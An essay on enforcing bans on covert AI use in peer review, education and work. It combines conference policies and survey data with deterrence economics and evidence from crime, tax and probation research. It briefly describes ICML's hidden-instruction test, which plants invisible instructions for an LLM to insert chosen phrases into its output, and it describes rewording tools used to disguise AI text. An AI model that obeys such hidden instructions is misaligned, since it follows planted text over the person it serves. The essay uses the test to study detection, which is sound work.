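# Can Severe Penalties Enforce Bans on Covert AI Use When Detection Is Unreliable?

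## What is being banned, and why is it hard to see?

Covert AI use means using an AI system for a task without telling the people who rely on the result, when a rule forbids such use or requires the user to declare it. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, conferences, universities and employers have written rules against covert use. They often cannot prove a violation, and some have set heavy penalties for the cases they can prove, hoping that severity will make up for weak detection.

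Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, is a simple example. Suppose a reviewer promises a conference not to use an LLM but, close to the deadline, pastes the paper into one and submits the assessment it produces. The authors receive a fluent page of criticism and a score, and cannot tell that nobody read their paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that several hundred reviewers broke such a promise at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

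Grading, hiring and the sign-off of safety-critical work have the same weakness, which is that a document seldom shows how the person responsible for it reached their conclusion. A sign-off is a named person's formal statement that they have checked a piece of work and take responsibility for it. An editor, a university, an employer or the operator of a bridge acts on a document because a particular person vouches for it. An inspection certificate looks the same whether the inspector spent two days on calculations or two minutes with a chatbot. A process record (version history, logs or notes that show how someone made the work) would distinguish the two, but reviewers and inspectors don't usually provide one. In grading and hiring, students and applicants can use AI covertly, and so can the people who assess them.

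### Rules, uses and traces

A total ban forbids AI for the whole task. ICML's stricter policy for 2026, for example, rules out LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use inside tools such as web search and spelling checkers. A polishing-only rule lets AI improve wording but not supply content or judgement. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports rules of this type at the journals *Nature* and *PNAS* and at conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery. Even these rules differ, since the Association's conferences forbid reviewers to put a paper's text into an LLM, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is private and secured.

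A disclosure rule permits some AI use if the user declares it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors and reviewers to declare any use of an LLM, even for help with grammar. ICLR desk-rejects (rejects without full review) papers whose authors used LLMs extensively without declaring it.

These rules regulate help with wording, information or judgement. An LLM can correct a reviewer's English, explain an unfamiliar method, or decide whether the paper is good.

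| Rule | Wording | Information | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Polishing-only rule | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| ICML's more permissive 2026 policy | Permitted | Mostly permitted | Forbidden |
| Disclosure rule (ICLR) | Permitted if declared | Permitted if declared | Not forbidden outright; the reviewer must declare it and answer for it |

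The line between information and judgement is unclear. Under ICML's more permissive policy, a reviewer may ask an LLM to clarify a passage but not to summarise the paper. The policy does not mention checking the mathematics. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 40.7% of respondents reviewing under that policy had asked an LLM to do this.

Wording taken from an LLM leaves the most evidence, because LLM prose has recognisable habits. A text detector is a classifier that uses these habits to judge, from the wording alone, whether AI wrote a text. Information taken from an LLM leaves a trace mainly when it is wrong, as when a review cites a paper that does not exist. Judgement taken from an LLM may leave no trace. If a reviewer asks an LLM for a paper's three main weaknesses and then describes them in their own words, the LLM has done the most important part of the job, but none of its wording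 appears in the review.

ICML used a different method, the hidden-instruction test, in which the document contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for an LLM to include chosen phrases in its output. The test catches people who upload the file and paste the answer, and Agarwal and colleagues say these may be only "the most egregious and careless uses".

So the evidence is most plentiful for the help that most institutions mind least. This is tolerable under a total ban, because any reliable trace of AI shows a violation. But AI wording proves very little if the rule allows polishing, since permitted use produces it too. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that permitting polishing would rule out certain detection tools, and that parts of their policy were "not realistically enforceable". A disclosure rule makes AI wording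 more useful as evidence, because it counts against an author who hasn't declared AI use. But a person can still hide that they delegated their judgement to AI by declaring only polishing.

Evidence from outside the text can be just as hard to get. In Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), employment lawyer Ailie Murray says employers may have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones. She adds that it is often unclear whether an employee used it to do the task or just to learn about the subject.

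### How much people conceal at work

Much of the evidence on concealment comes from anonymous surveys, because the finished work reveals so little. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They drew respondents from online panels and matched them to each country's adult population by age, gender and region. Gillespie and Lockey report in *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns* that 32,352 of the respondents were employees.

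The study's headline result is that 57% of employees who use AI at work admit that they have not been open about it, for example by "presenting AI-generated content as their own or avoiding revealing" their use. The study's executive summary has "and" instead of "or", and Kim and colleagues repeat that wording. When the two behaviors were reported separately, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had presented AI content as their own. At least 61% had therefore done one or the other and at most 55% had done both, so the 57% matches neither wording. It looks like an average of the two answers.

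These shares also include people who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% had avoided revealing their use and 39% had presented AI content as their own.

Not all of this is covert AI use as defined above, which requires breaking a rule. Only 34% of employees said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, and 6% said it had a ban. Of those who used AI, 56% had done so without knowing whether it was allowed. The closest measure of rule-breaking is the 44% who said they had used AI in ways that went against policies or guidelines. Among students, the figure was 59%. Gillespie and colleagues warn that even anonymous respondents may underreport this.

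Gillespie and colleagues found that breaches such as uploading company information to public AI tools were most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. They take this as a sign that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They cover only employees who use AI, which leaves out anyone who obeyed a ban by not using it, so 67% is not the share of all staff who break bans. A ban also turns conduct that would be acceptable elsewhere into a breach, and some employers may have imposed one because they already had a problem.

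Narrower survey questions produce lower estimates. In a Deloitte survey of 25,000 UK workers, described in Claims Journal, almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. The same article cites a Microsoft figure of 71% for unauthorised use. Estimates that far apart suggest that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded, and no survey of this kind gives a firm rate of violation.

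### Reasons for and against the rules

Independent judgement is the reason closest to the purpose of peer review. Of 609 ICML reviewers who told Kim and colleagues why they had not used an LLM, 22.2% mentioned independence, ownership or responsibility. One reviewer who did use an LLM said it might sometimes have led them to change their final judgement. Independence also matters across reviewers, because three who consult the same model may give something closer to one opinion than three.

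Confidentiality applies even when the AI's help is excellent. Authors submit unpublished work, and an employer's files may hold customer data or trade secrets. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 48% of employees who used AI had put company information into a public AI tool. Accountability requires a person who can defend the result. ICLR requires a human author even for research produced entirely by an LLM.

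Fairness covers what people owe to those they judge and those they compete with. Some reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they owed authors the kind of reading they would want for their own papers. A student who obeys a ban competes for grades with students who break it.

Some work also serves as evidence of skill, which matters most in coursework and job tests. An undergraduate essay on the causes of the First World War is useful because it shows what the student can do. Among students who use AI, 77% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had at some time felt unable to complete their work without it, and for those students a good essay may be weak evidence of unaided ability. A bridge inspection report, by contrast, is useful if its findings are correct, whoever drafted the text, so the case for a rule there rests on accountability and on whether anyone really checked.

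The main argument against bans is that people lose the benefits of using AI. In organisations that use AI, 67% of employees said it had made work more efficient and 58% said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions. Among ICML reviewers who used LLMs, 76.3% said they saved time, though 12.5% said they spent more. These figures are all self-reported, and Kim and colleagues caution that users tend to overestimate the benefits.

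A total ban also hinders reviewers who work in English as a second language much more than fluent writers, who lose little. Agarwal and colleagues, who ran two small surveys of past reviewers (150 and 74 replies) before they wrote the ICML policy, found that about 40% would be hampered without LLM help in writing and might stop reviewing. They did not break the figure down by first language, so the size of the extra burden on second-language writers is unknown. Many people could probably face it, since about a third of Kim and colleagues' respondents had spent less than three years at an institution that worked mainly in English.

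Some reviewers in that survey raised a different objection, that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Whether they are right depends on how often an institution catches violators, how often it accuses innocent people, and the consequences of each.

### Measuring enforcement

Suppose 1,000 students hand in an essay under a total ban, and 100 of them used an LLM. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are violations, is 10%. A text detector flags 50 of the 100 violators, so its *detection rate*, the share of violations that it flags, is 50%. It also flags 45 of the 900 students who complied, so its *false-positive rate*, the share of compliant cases that it flags, is 5%.

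The university now has 95 flagged essays, and 50 of them are violations. The *predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are actual violations, is 50 out of 95, or about 53%. For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is

predictive value = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Nearly half of the accused students here are innocent, even though the false-positive rate, the share of compliant students who are flagged, is 5%. A flag is weaker evidence against any one student when fewer students break the ban. If only 20 of the 1,000 students had used an LLM, the same detector would flag 10 of them along with 49 compliant students, and the predictive value would drop to 17%.

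Not every flagged violator is punished. Suppose the university finds enough further evidence to punish 20 of the 100 violators in the original example. *Certainty*, the probability that an institution catches and punishes a violator, is then 20%, well below the detection rate. *Severity* is how much the punishment harms the person who receives it, and the same sanction can harm one person much more than another. If each punished student loses one year of study, the *expected penalty*, the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, is a fifth of a year. The university could double the expected penalty by punishing 40 violators instead of 20, or by still punishing 20 but taking two years from each.

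## Can a larger penalty make up for a small chance of being caught?

The idea that heavier punishment can compensate for weak detection goes back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. The economist Gary Becker expressed this idea mathematically in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, a person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and resources.

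Let *b* now stand for the benefit of breaking a rule, *p* for certainty and *F* for severity, with *b* and *F* in the same units. In the simplest version of the model, people care only about the average outcome, and a person breaks the rule if

*b* > *pF*.

Suppose an LLM saves a student one day's work on an essay, so *b* = 1 and the penalty *F* is measured in days. If the university punishes 5% of violators, a student who cheats expects to lose 0.05*F* days, so the penalty deters cheating if *F* exceeds 1/0.05, or 20 days. If the university punishes only 1%, *F* must exceed 100 days. A one-year suspension exceeds both thresholds, so by this calculation it would deter cheating at either rate.

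Catching more violators takes investigators and hearings, while a longer suspension takes only a change in the regulations. An institution that catches a tenth as many people and punishes each ten times as heavily leaves *pF* unchanged and spends less on enforcement. Becker concluded that, if people respond only to *pF*, the cheapest policy is "lowering p arbitrarily close to zero" and raising the punishment to match. The argument also holds when punishment costs money. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) apply it to prison in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economic theory. A tenth as many prisoners serving sentences ten times as long cost about the same to hold.

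Becker accepted Bentham's rule when an institution can choose *F* but not *p*, though not in general. If it can choose both, a more harmful offence often justifies more detection as well as more punishment. Institutions that ban covert AI use are close to the first case, because the available technology largely fixes *p*, at least in the short run.

Bans on covert AI use usually have a different aim from the economists' fines. Polinsky and Shavell set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that people break the rule only when they gain more than others lose. If a paper's authors lose three days to a covertly generated review and *p* is 0.05, this formula gives a fine of 60 days. A conference that simply wants reviewers to obey only has to outweigh the one day each reviewer saves, so a penalty of just over 20 days is enough.

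### What limits the penalty

Every institution is limited in how severely it can punish. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, a university can at most expel a student, and a conference can do little to punish a reviewer who never submits papers to it. If the worst available penalty is as bad for the offender as losing 10 days, and cheating saves one day, the institution has to punish more than one in ten violators to deter cheating.

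The benefit can be large too. A student who expects to fail a degree without AI can gain the degree by cheating, and expulsion takes away only what the student would have lost anyway. *b* and *F* are then about equal, so *p* would have to be close to 1. Raising *F* can also reduce *p*, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, as Becker noted.

A heavy penalty for small offences also removes a reason to avoid larger ones. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler observed that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the extra penalty that discourages the worse of two offences. If a university expels students for any use of AI, a student who has already used an LLM to correct the grammar in a paper faces no heavier penalty for letting it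 write the conclusion.

Polinsky and Shavell note that an institution can also create marginal deterrence through detection, as when police work harder to find kidnappers who kill. With covert AI use, the lesser offence tends to be easier to detect, because copied wording is easier to trace than borrowed judgement. Under a flat penalty, the expected punishment may therefore be highest for the lesser offence. Lighter penalties for lesser uses would restore some marginal deterrence, but they might be too light to deter those uses at all.

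The simple model also assumes that people are indifferent to risk. A 50% chance of losing 2 days and a 5% chance of losing 20 both mean losing one day on average, but the second is riskier. Severity therefore deters people who dislike risk more than the simple model implies, while people who like risk respond more to the certainty of punishment. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to certainty than to severity. He reasoned that if this is true, offenders must on balance like risk, at least at the levels of punishment they face.

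Stigma is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require offenders to enjoy gambling. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues that disapproval from friends and family and loss of standing may hurt offenders far more than the official punishment, and may depend mostly on whether the authorities catch them. Suppose that for a student, the embarrassment and lost trust of being exposed as a cheat are as bad as losing 8 days, and the official penalty is as bad as losing another 2. With *p* = 0.05, the expected penalty is half a day. Doubling *p* raises it to a full day, but doubling the official penalty raises it only to 0.6 days.

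Long penalties also deter less than their length suggests, because most people give less weight to the distant future. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether the threat is a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. The average time in prison is the same. But for someone who cares about each year only 70% as much as the year before it, ten years in prison are only about 3.2 times as bad as one, so the one-in-1,000 threat has about a third of the force of the one-in-100 threat. Long bans from a conference or a profession lose force in the same way.

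A delay before punishment starts has a less predictable effect. Nagin notes that people always gain by putting off a fine, but may reasonably want to get other punishments over with. A student waiting months for a misconduct hearing might find the wait itself a punishment.

### Punishing people who complied

The argument so far assumes that only violators are punished. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, a point Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png, who made it in 1986. Fear of punishment gives people a reason to obey only if obeying makes punishment less likely.

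Let *q* be the probability that the institution punishes a violator, and *e* the probability that it punishes someone who complied. A student who cheats expects to end up with *b* − *qF*, and a student who complies expects −*eF*. Complying is better if −*eF* is greater than *b* − *qF*, which is the same as

(*q* − *e*)*F* > *b*.

*e* need not equal a detector's false-positive rate, because some wrongly flagged students will clear their names. The table shows the result for *b* = 1 and *q* = 0.05.

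| Chance of punishing a compliant student (*e*) | Penalty must exceed (1/(0.05 − *e*)) | Compliant student's expected loss at that penalty | Chance of at least one wrongful punishment in 20 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 days | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 20.4 days | 0.02 days | 2% |
| 0.01 | 25 days | 0.25 days | 18% |
| 0.03 | 50 days | 1.5 days | 46% |
| 0.05 | No penalty is enough | – | 64% |

An error rate of one in a thousand hardly matters. With *e* = 0.03, the difference between *q* and *e* is only 0.02, so the penalty must exceed 50 days. At 50 days, each compliant student expects to lose 0.03 × 50, or 1.5 days per essay, more than the one day that cheating saves. The last column assumes that errors on different essays are independent. If a detector reacts to a student's normal style, the errors will fall repeatedly on the same people.

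A larger penalty cannot make up for a low ratio of *q*, the chance that a violator is punished, to *e*, the chance that a compliant person is punished. At the lowest penalty that deters, a compliant person expects to lose *b* × *e*/(*q* − *e*), where *b* is the gain from cheating. This loss is more than *b* if violators are less than twice as likely to be punished as compliant people. If *e* equals *q*, the size of the penalty has no effect on the choice. If *e* is higher than *q*, as it could be when experienced cheats know how to avoid detection and honest students don't, a larger penalty makes cheating more attractive.

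It can therefore make sense to catch fewer people. Suppose the university in the table's fourth row demands stronger proof, which cuts *e* from 0.03 to 0.01 but also cuts *q* from 0.05 to 0.04. The penalty needed falls from 50 days to about 33, and the compliant student's expected loss falls from 1.5 days to a third of a day. Stigler described the opposite extreme, in which an enforcement agency could easily catch most guilty people because nobody limited how many innocent people it charged and convicted.

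A penalty that deters everyone still falls on innocent students. If all 1,000 students on a course comply and *e* = 0.03, the university wrongly punishes about 30 of them for each essay.

Some people will respond by leaving. With a penalty of 50 days and *e* = 0.03, a person who cheats expects to lose 1.5 days (1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5), the same as a person who complies, so only people who don't take part avoid the loss. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from activities that society wants. Students on a compulsory course have little choice, but a volunteer reviewer can decline the next invitation.

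Others may stay and take more care than the rule requires, which Polinsky and Shavell also describe. A student might stop using a permitted spell checker, or deliberately write less fluently, so that their work doesn't look LLM-written.

### Concealment

Covert AI users can also make themselves harder to catch by rewording the output, running it through a second tool that disguises its style, or inventing notes and drafts. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) found that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

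Take *b* = 1, *q* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.001 again. Suppose that concealment costs a student half a day and reduces the probability of punishment to 0.01. The student now has three options:

- cheat openly, and expect 1 − 0.05*F*;
- cheat and conceal it, and expect 1 − 0.5 − 0.01*F*, or 0.5 − 0.01*F*;
- comply, and expect −0.001*F*.

A student who uses AI does better by concealing it once 0.5 − 0.01*F* is greater than 1 − 0.05*F*. This happens when 0.04*F* exceeds 0.5, or *F* exceeds 12.5 days. To deter a student who conceals, −0.001*F* must be greater than 0.5 − 0.01*F*, so 0.009*F* must exceed 0.5 and *F* must exceed about 56 days. Without concealment, 20.4 days would have been enough.

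| Penalty (*F*) | Cheat openly | Cheat and conceal | Comply | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.01 | Cheat openly |
| 13 days | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.01 | Cheat and conceal |
| 30 days | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.03 | Cheat and conceal |
| 60 days | −2.00 | −0.10 | −0.06 | Comply |

A penalty between 12.5 and 56 days makes students hide their cheating better but doesn't reduce it. If 100 students cheat, the university punishes about five of them when the penalty is 10 days and about one when it is 13. All 100 still cheat, but the 80% drop in recorded cases may look like a success from the outside.

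The result depends on how long concealment takes. If it takes only a tenth of a day, which seems realistic for someone who asks a second tool to reword a page, students begin to conceal once the penalty exceeds 2.5 days, and deterring them requires a penalty of more than 100 days. If it takes nine-tenths of a day, it uses up nearly all the time the LLM saved. Concealment then no longer makes cheating worthwhile for students who would otherwise be deterred, and a penalty of 20.4 days is enough again. An institution can therefore reduce the penalty it needs by making concealment take more work, for example by asking for a process record that a cheat would have to forge. Tabbach and Nussim's *Controlling Avoidance* distinguishes such prevention from punishing concealment afterwards, and finds that prevention, where feasible, does reduce the incentive to conceal.

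Concealment is most damaging when the institution also makes many mistakes. With *e* = 0.03, a student who cheats and conceals it is less likely to be punished (0.01) than one who complies. No penalty will then deter concealed cheating, and every increase in the penalty makes it more attractive relative to complying.

*Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that heavier punishment can even increase the number of offences when offenders are able to avoid punishment. An example that ignores wrongful punishment shows one way this could happen. A student has two essays, and cheating would save a day on one and half a day on the other. A disguising tool costs the equivalent of 0.95 days, works for both essays, and cuts the chance of punishment for each from 0.05 to 0.01.

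With a penalty of 12 days, the student does best by cheating openly on the longer essay only, for an expected gain of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4 days. Buying the tool and cheating on both essays would give 1.5 − 0.95 − 0.24, or 0.31. If the university raises the penalty to 16 days, cheating openly on the longer essay gives only 0.2, while buying the tool and cheating on both gives 1.5 − 0.95 − 0.32, or 0.23. The higher penalty therefore leads the student to buy the tool and cheat twice. Tools for disguising AI use would create this incentive if people buy them once and use them repeatedly.

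Tabbach's *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* questions the general claim that sanctions should stay below the maximum when offenders can conceal their offences. Concealment is a burden on offenders, so it can stand in for punishments that burden society more, such as prison. For a reviewer who cheats, an afternoon spent rewording an LLM's review works like a small fine. This defence of severe penalties is weaker where concealment takes minutes, and the submitted paper still gets a review that rests on an LLM's judgement.

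### Conscience, norms and beliefs

The model leaves out people who obey because they think they should. Conscience can be added as *c*, the guilt a person feels about cheating whether or not anyone finds out. If the model includes wrongful punishment but not concealment, the person complies when (*q* − *e*)*F* + *c* exceeds *b*. With *c* at 0.6 and the other numbers as before (*b* = 1, *q* = 0.05, *e* = 0.001), a penalty of a little over 8 days is enough. If *c* is greater than 1, the person complies without any penalty. An institution that sets its penalty high enough to deter students with no scruples also imposes that penalty on conscientious students when it wrongly finds them guilty.

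Norms make *c* change with circumstances. A reviewer who thinks every colleague uses an LLM may feel foolish rather than honest for refusing, and a rule that most people consider reasonable will need less enforcement than one they resent. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) argue in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* that psychological and social influences would help the economic model explain crime better. They think economists can add these while keeping Becker's central idea that people choose whether to offend.

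People also respond to the chance of punishment they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Suppose the university punishes 5% of violators but students think it punishes 1%. With *e* = 0.001 and no concealment, the penalty must exceed 1/(0.01 − 0.001), or 111 days, to deter them, rather than 20.4. If they think it punishes 20%, about 5 days is enough. Few people have good information about a new rule, so an exaggerated belief in detection could make a modest penalty work for a while, until enough students cheat and notice that nothing happens. A student who thinks the university accuses people more or less at random sees no difference between *q* and *e*, so they have no reason to fear cheating more than honest work.

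## What has research on crime, tax and doping found?

Research on crime gives more support to catching more offenders than to punishing them harder. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed mainly the previous twenty years of work by economists. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but "far less evidence that crime responds to the severity of criminal sanctions". Nagin, who also covers the work of criminologists, agrees, but says the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is almost entirely about the chance of being caught.

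To punish an offender, the police have to catch them, a prosecutor has to bring charges, a court has to convict and a judge has to impose a sentence, so the certainty of punishment is the product of four probabilities. If each is 50%, an offender has about a 6% chance of punishment, and raising any one of them to 100% doubles that chance. In Becker's model, it doesn't matter which one rises. But researchers have little evidence on whether a higher chance of conviction after arrest deters crime. A university that followed this evidence would try to detect more violations before trying to convict more of the students it already suspects.

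### Why certainty and severity are hard to tell apart

In the simplest version of Becker's model, only *pF* matters, so a 10% rise in the chance of punishment deters crime as much as a 10% rise in its severity. Economists compare the two using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in crime that goes with a 1% change in either one. If the elasticity for sentence length is −0.1, making sentences 10% longer reduces crime by about 1%.

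Measuring either elasticity is difficult. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s compared American states that punished crime differently, but crime also affects punishment. A state with a crime wave may lengthen its sentences, and long sentences will then seem to go with more crime. Studies from the 1990s on followed states over time, but related crime to the number of prisoners per head. That number rises whether courts imprison more people or impose longer sentences, so Nagin considers these studies of little use for measuring deterrence.

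Prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders away from potential victims, which criminologists call incapacitation. A conference that bans a reviewer for two years gets the same benefit, because it will receive no AI reviews from that person in that time, even if the ban deters nobody else.

The better studies examine cases in which one thing changed and the rest stayed roughly the same. Even these are less reliable than they look. Roodman (2017) reviewed about three dozen of them in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He obtained or rebuilt the data for eight and found significant statistical problems in seven. His reanalysis substantially changed the interpretation of four.

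### More police and more audits

Nagin thinks the most convincing evidence on policing comes from sudden changes in police numbers that had nothing to do with crime. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud rose less. In Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall reportedly increased by half during four periods of high terrorism alert in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell.

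Experiments support the same conclusion. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at a random selection of high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. A later review of nine such evaluations found significant reductions in seven, and no sign that crime had simply moved to nearby areas.

These effects are consistent but not always large. A fall of 6% to 13% after a doubling of patrols is an elasticity of only about −0.1 to −0.2. A literature survey cited by Roodman puts the elasticity of crime with respect to policing at −0.35. Patrols are also an imperfect measure of the chance of being caught, which may rise by a smaller percentage than the number of officers.

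Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by being visible before it happens, which he calls their sentinel role, and less by catching offenders afterwards. Faster responses to emergency calls don't seem to catch more offenders, and better investigations probably don't either. An invigilator in an exam hall is a sentinel. A text detector is closer to an investigator, because it examines an essay after the student has submitted it, and there is much less evidence that investigators deter.

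Tax evasion is more like covert AI use than robbery is, because the violation is a false or incomplete statement in a document. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Half of them, chosen at random, were thoroughly audited, and the other half were not audited. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

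Taxpayers in the audits evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that a third party had also reported to the tax authority, as employers do with wages, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties report 95% of all Danish income, so these figures imply that Danes evade tax on about 2% of their income overall. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, attributes the low overall rate more to this reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

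The comparison between the two kinds of income was not randomised, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. The letters give stronger evidence. They made people report more income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of audit. The letters changed people's beliefs about the chance of being caught without changing the penalty. Being audited one year also made people report substantially more the next, which suggests they had revised their estimate of the risk.

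A company that runs an LLM is somewhat like an employer, because its records may show that a reviewer pasted in a confidential paper. But it doesn't send those records to the conference, so a reviewer's promise not to use AI is more like self-reported income. Danes failed to declare a large share of such income even though they could be audited.

### Short, quick punishments in Hawaii

If certainty matters so much, a mild punishment that follows nearly every violation should work well. Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, tried this with people on probation, who stay out of prison as long as they obey certain rules. Many had failed or missed drug tests, sometimes as many as ten, before their probation officers told the court. Officers had also scheduled the tests weeks ahead, so anyone who could stay off drugs for three days could pass.

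Alm's programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), made the tests unpredictable. Each morning people phoned a hotline to find out whether they had a test that day, and in the first two months they were tested at least once a week. Anyone who failed went to jail briefly, usually after a hearing within 72 hours.

Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial with 493 people. After a year, 13% of those assigned to HOPE had failed a drug test, compared with 46% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group had also spent about half as many days behind bars (138 against 267), even though HOPE was much quicker to jail people. The effect on those who took part may have been larger, because 30% of the people assigned to HOPE never came to their enrolment hearing.

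The US Justice Department then funded trials on the mainland. Roodman gives the share of people arrested in each:

| Trial | People | Follow-up | Arrested on ordinary probation | Arrested under HOPE or a similar programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 493 | 12 months | 47% | 21% |
| Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas | 1,504 | 650 days | 44% | 40% |
| Delaware | 384 | 18 months | 56% | 53% |

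The small reductions on the mainland could be due to chance, though the one in the four-state trial is somewhat unlikely to be. Poor execution does not obviously explain why the reductions were small. The four sites mostly punished violations as planned and held most hearings within a week, though they struggled to hold them within three days. Kleiman blamed a rigid design that ignored local conditions, while Alm blamed departures from the original model. Alm also said that HOPE had never relied on sanctions alone but included treatment and encouragement. However, the mainland programmes generally offered more than sanctions too.

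Even the Hawaiian results became less clear with time. After 76 months, 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the control group had been arrested for a new crime, a difference that could easily be chance. By then 35% of the control group had joined HOPE, which would have narrowed the gap. The control group's figure was also 47% after one year, so the two follow-ups probably counted arrests differently. A clearer difference remained in returns to prison, with 13% of the HOPE group returning compared with 27% of the control group.

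HOPE had a quick test for the forbidden conduct, which enforcers of AI bans lack. Roodman notes that swift and certain punishment has worked where violations are easy to detect, but that most crimes are not easy to detect. The mainland trials suggest that such punishment can have less effect than hoped even when violations are easy to detect.

### Very long sentences

California tried the opposite approach with its 1994 "three strikes" law. A conviction for a serious or violent felony counted as a strike. Someone with two strikes could be sentenced to 25 years to life for any further felony, even a fairly minor one.

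Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's three-strikes law by comparing people who had two strikes with people who had narrowly avoided a second. The second group had also faced two charges that could have counted as strikes, but one had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. After their release, people with two strikes were arrested less often, by about 20% according to Nagin and 15% a year in Roodman's reanalysis of the California data. Helland and Tabarrok put the average sentence for a third strike at 22 years, compared with perhaps 64 months without the law. So the threat of a sentence four times as long reduced arrests by about 15%, an elasticity of −0.12.

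Roodman doubts that the law caused even this reduction. The people with two strikes had been arrested less often before the study (7.6 times on average, against 8.5), so they may have been less inclined to commit crimes anyway. The reduction was also concentrated in drug offences, where they had 31% fewer arrests. For the major violent and property crimes in the FBI's standard statistics, the difference was 0.3%, though with a wide margin of error.

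Helland and Tabarrok sensibly addressed the worry that the groups were different by repeating the comparison in other states. They found no gap in Illinois and New York, which had no such law, and found one in Texas, which had a similar law. But Roodman points out that the Texan groups differed from each other even more than the Californian ones did, and that one Texan group had only 39 people.

Many American states move people from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones on their eighteenth birthday, which provides another test. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed 64,073 young people in Florida and found no significant drop in offending at that age. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men in a national survey knew their risk of jail had risen. On average, they put the increase for stealing a car at 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they admitted. Adult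 courts make punishment both heavier and more likely after arrest, so these studies also support Nagin's view that the chance of being caught matters most.

Severe penalties may even lead some offenders to commit worse crimes. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, compared states over time and found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They attribute the increase to a few criminals who, fearing the new penalties, killed victims and witnesses who might identify them. This is an extreme form of the concealment that Malik modelled. The estimates are doubtful, however. Twenty-four states passed their laws between 1993 and 1995, so other changes in those years could have affected the results, and a rise of about a quarter seems a lot for a few criminals to have caused.

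### Evidence that severity matters

The best evidence that harsher penalties deter crime comes from Italy, where a pardon released about 22,000 prisoners, more than a third of the total, on 1 August 2006. The pardon suspended up to the last three years of each sentence. Released prisoners who committed another crime within five years and received a new sentence of more than two years also had to serve the suspended part of their old one.

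As a result, people who had committed similar crimes faced different punishments if they offended again. Suppose two people were serving three-year sentences, and one had served one year and the other two when they were pardoned. After another serious conviction, the first would have two extra years to serve and the second only one. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, used these differences to measure how the former prisoners responded to the threat of extra prison time.

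Each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. The average suspended sentence was 14.5 months, which implies a reduction of about 2.3 points, or a fifth of the base rate. The elasticity is −0.74, roughly six times the estimate for California.

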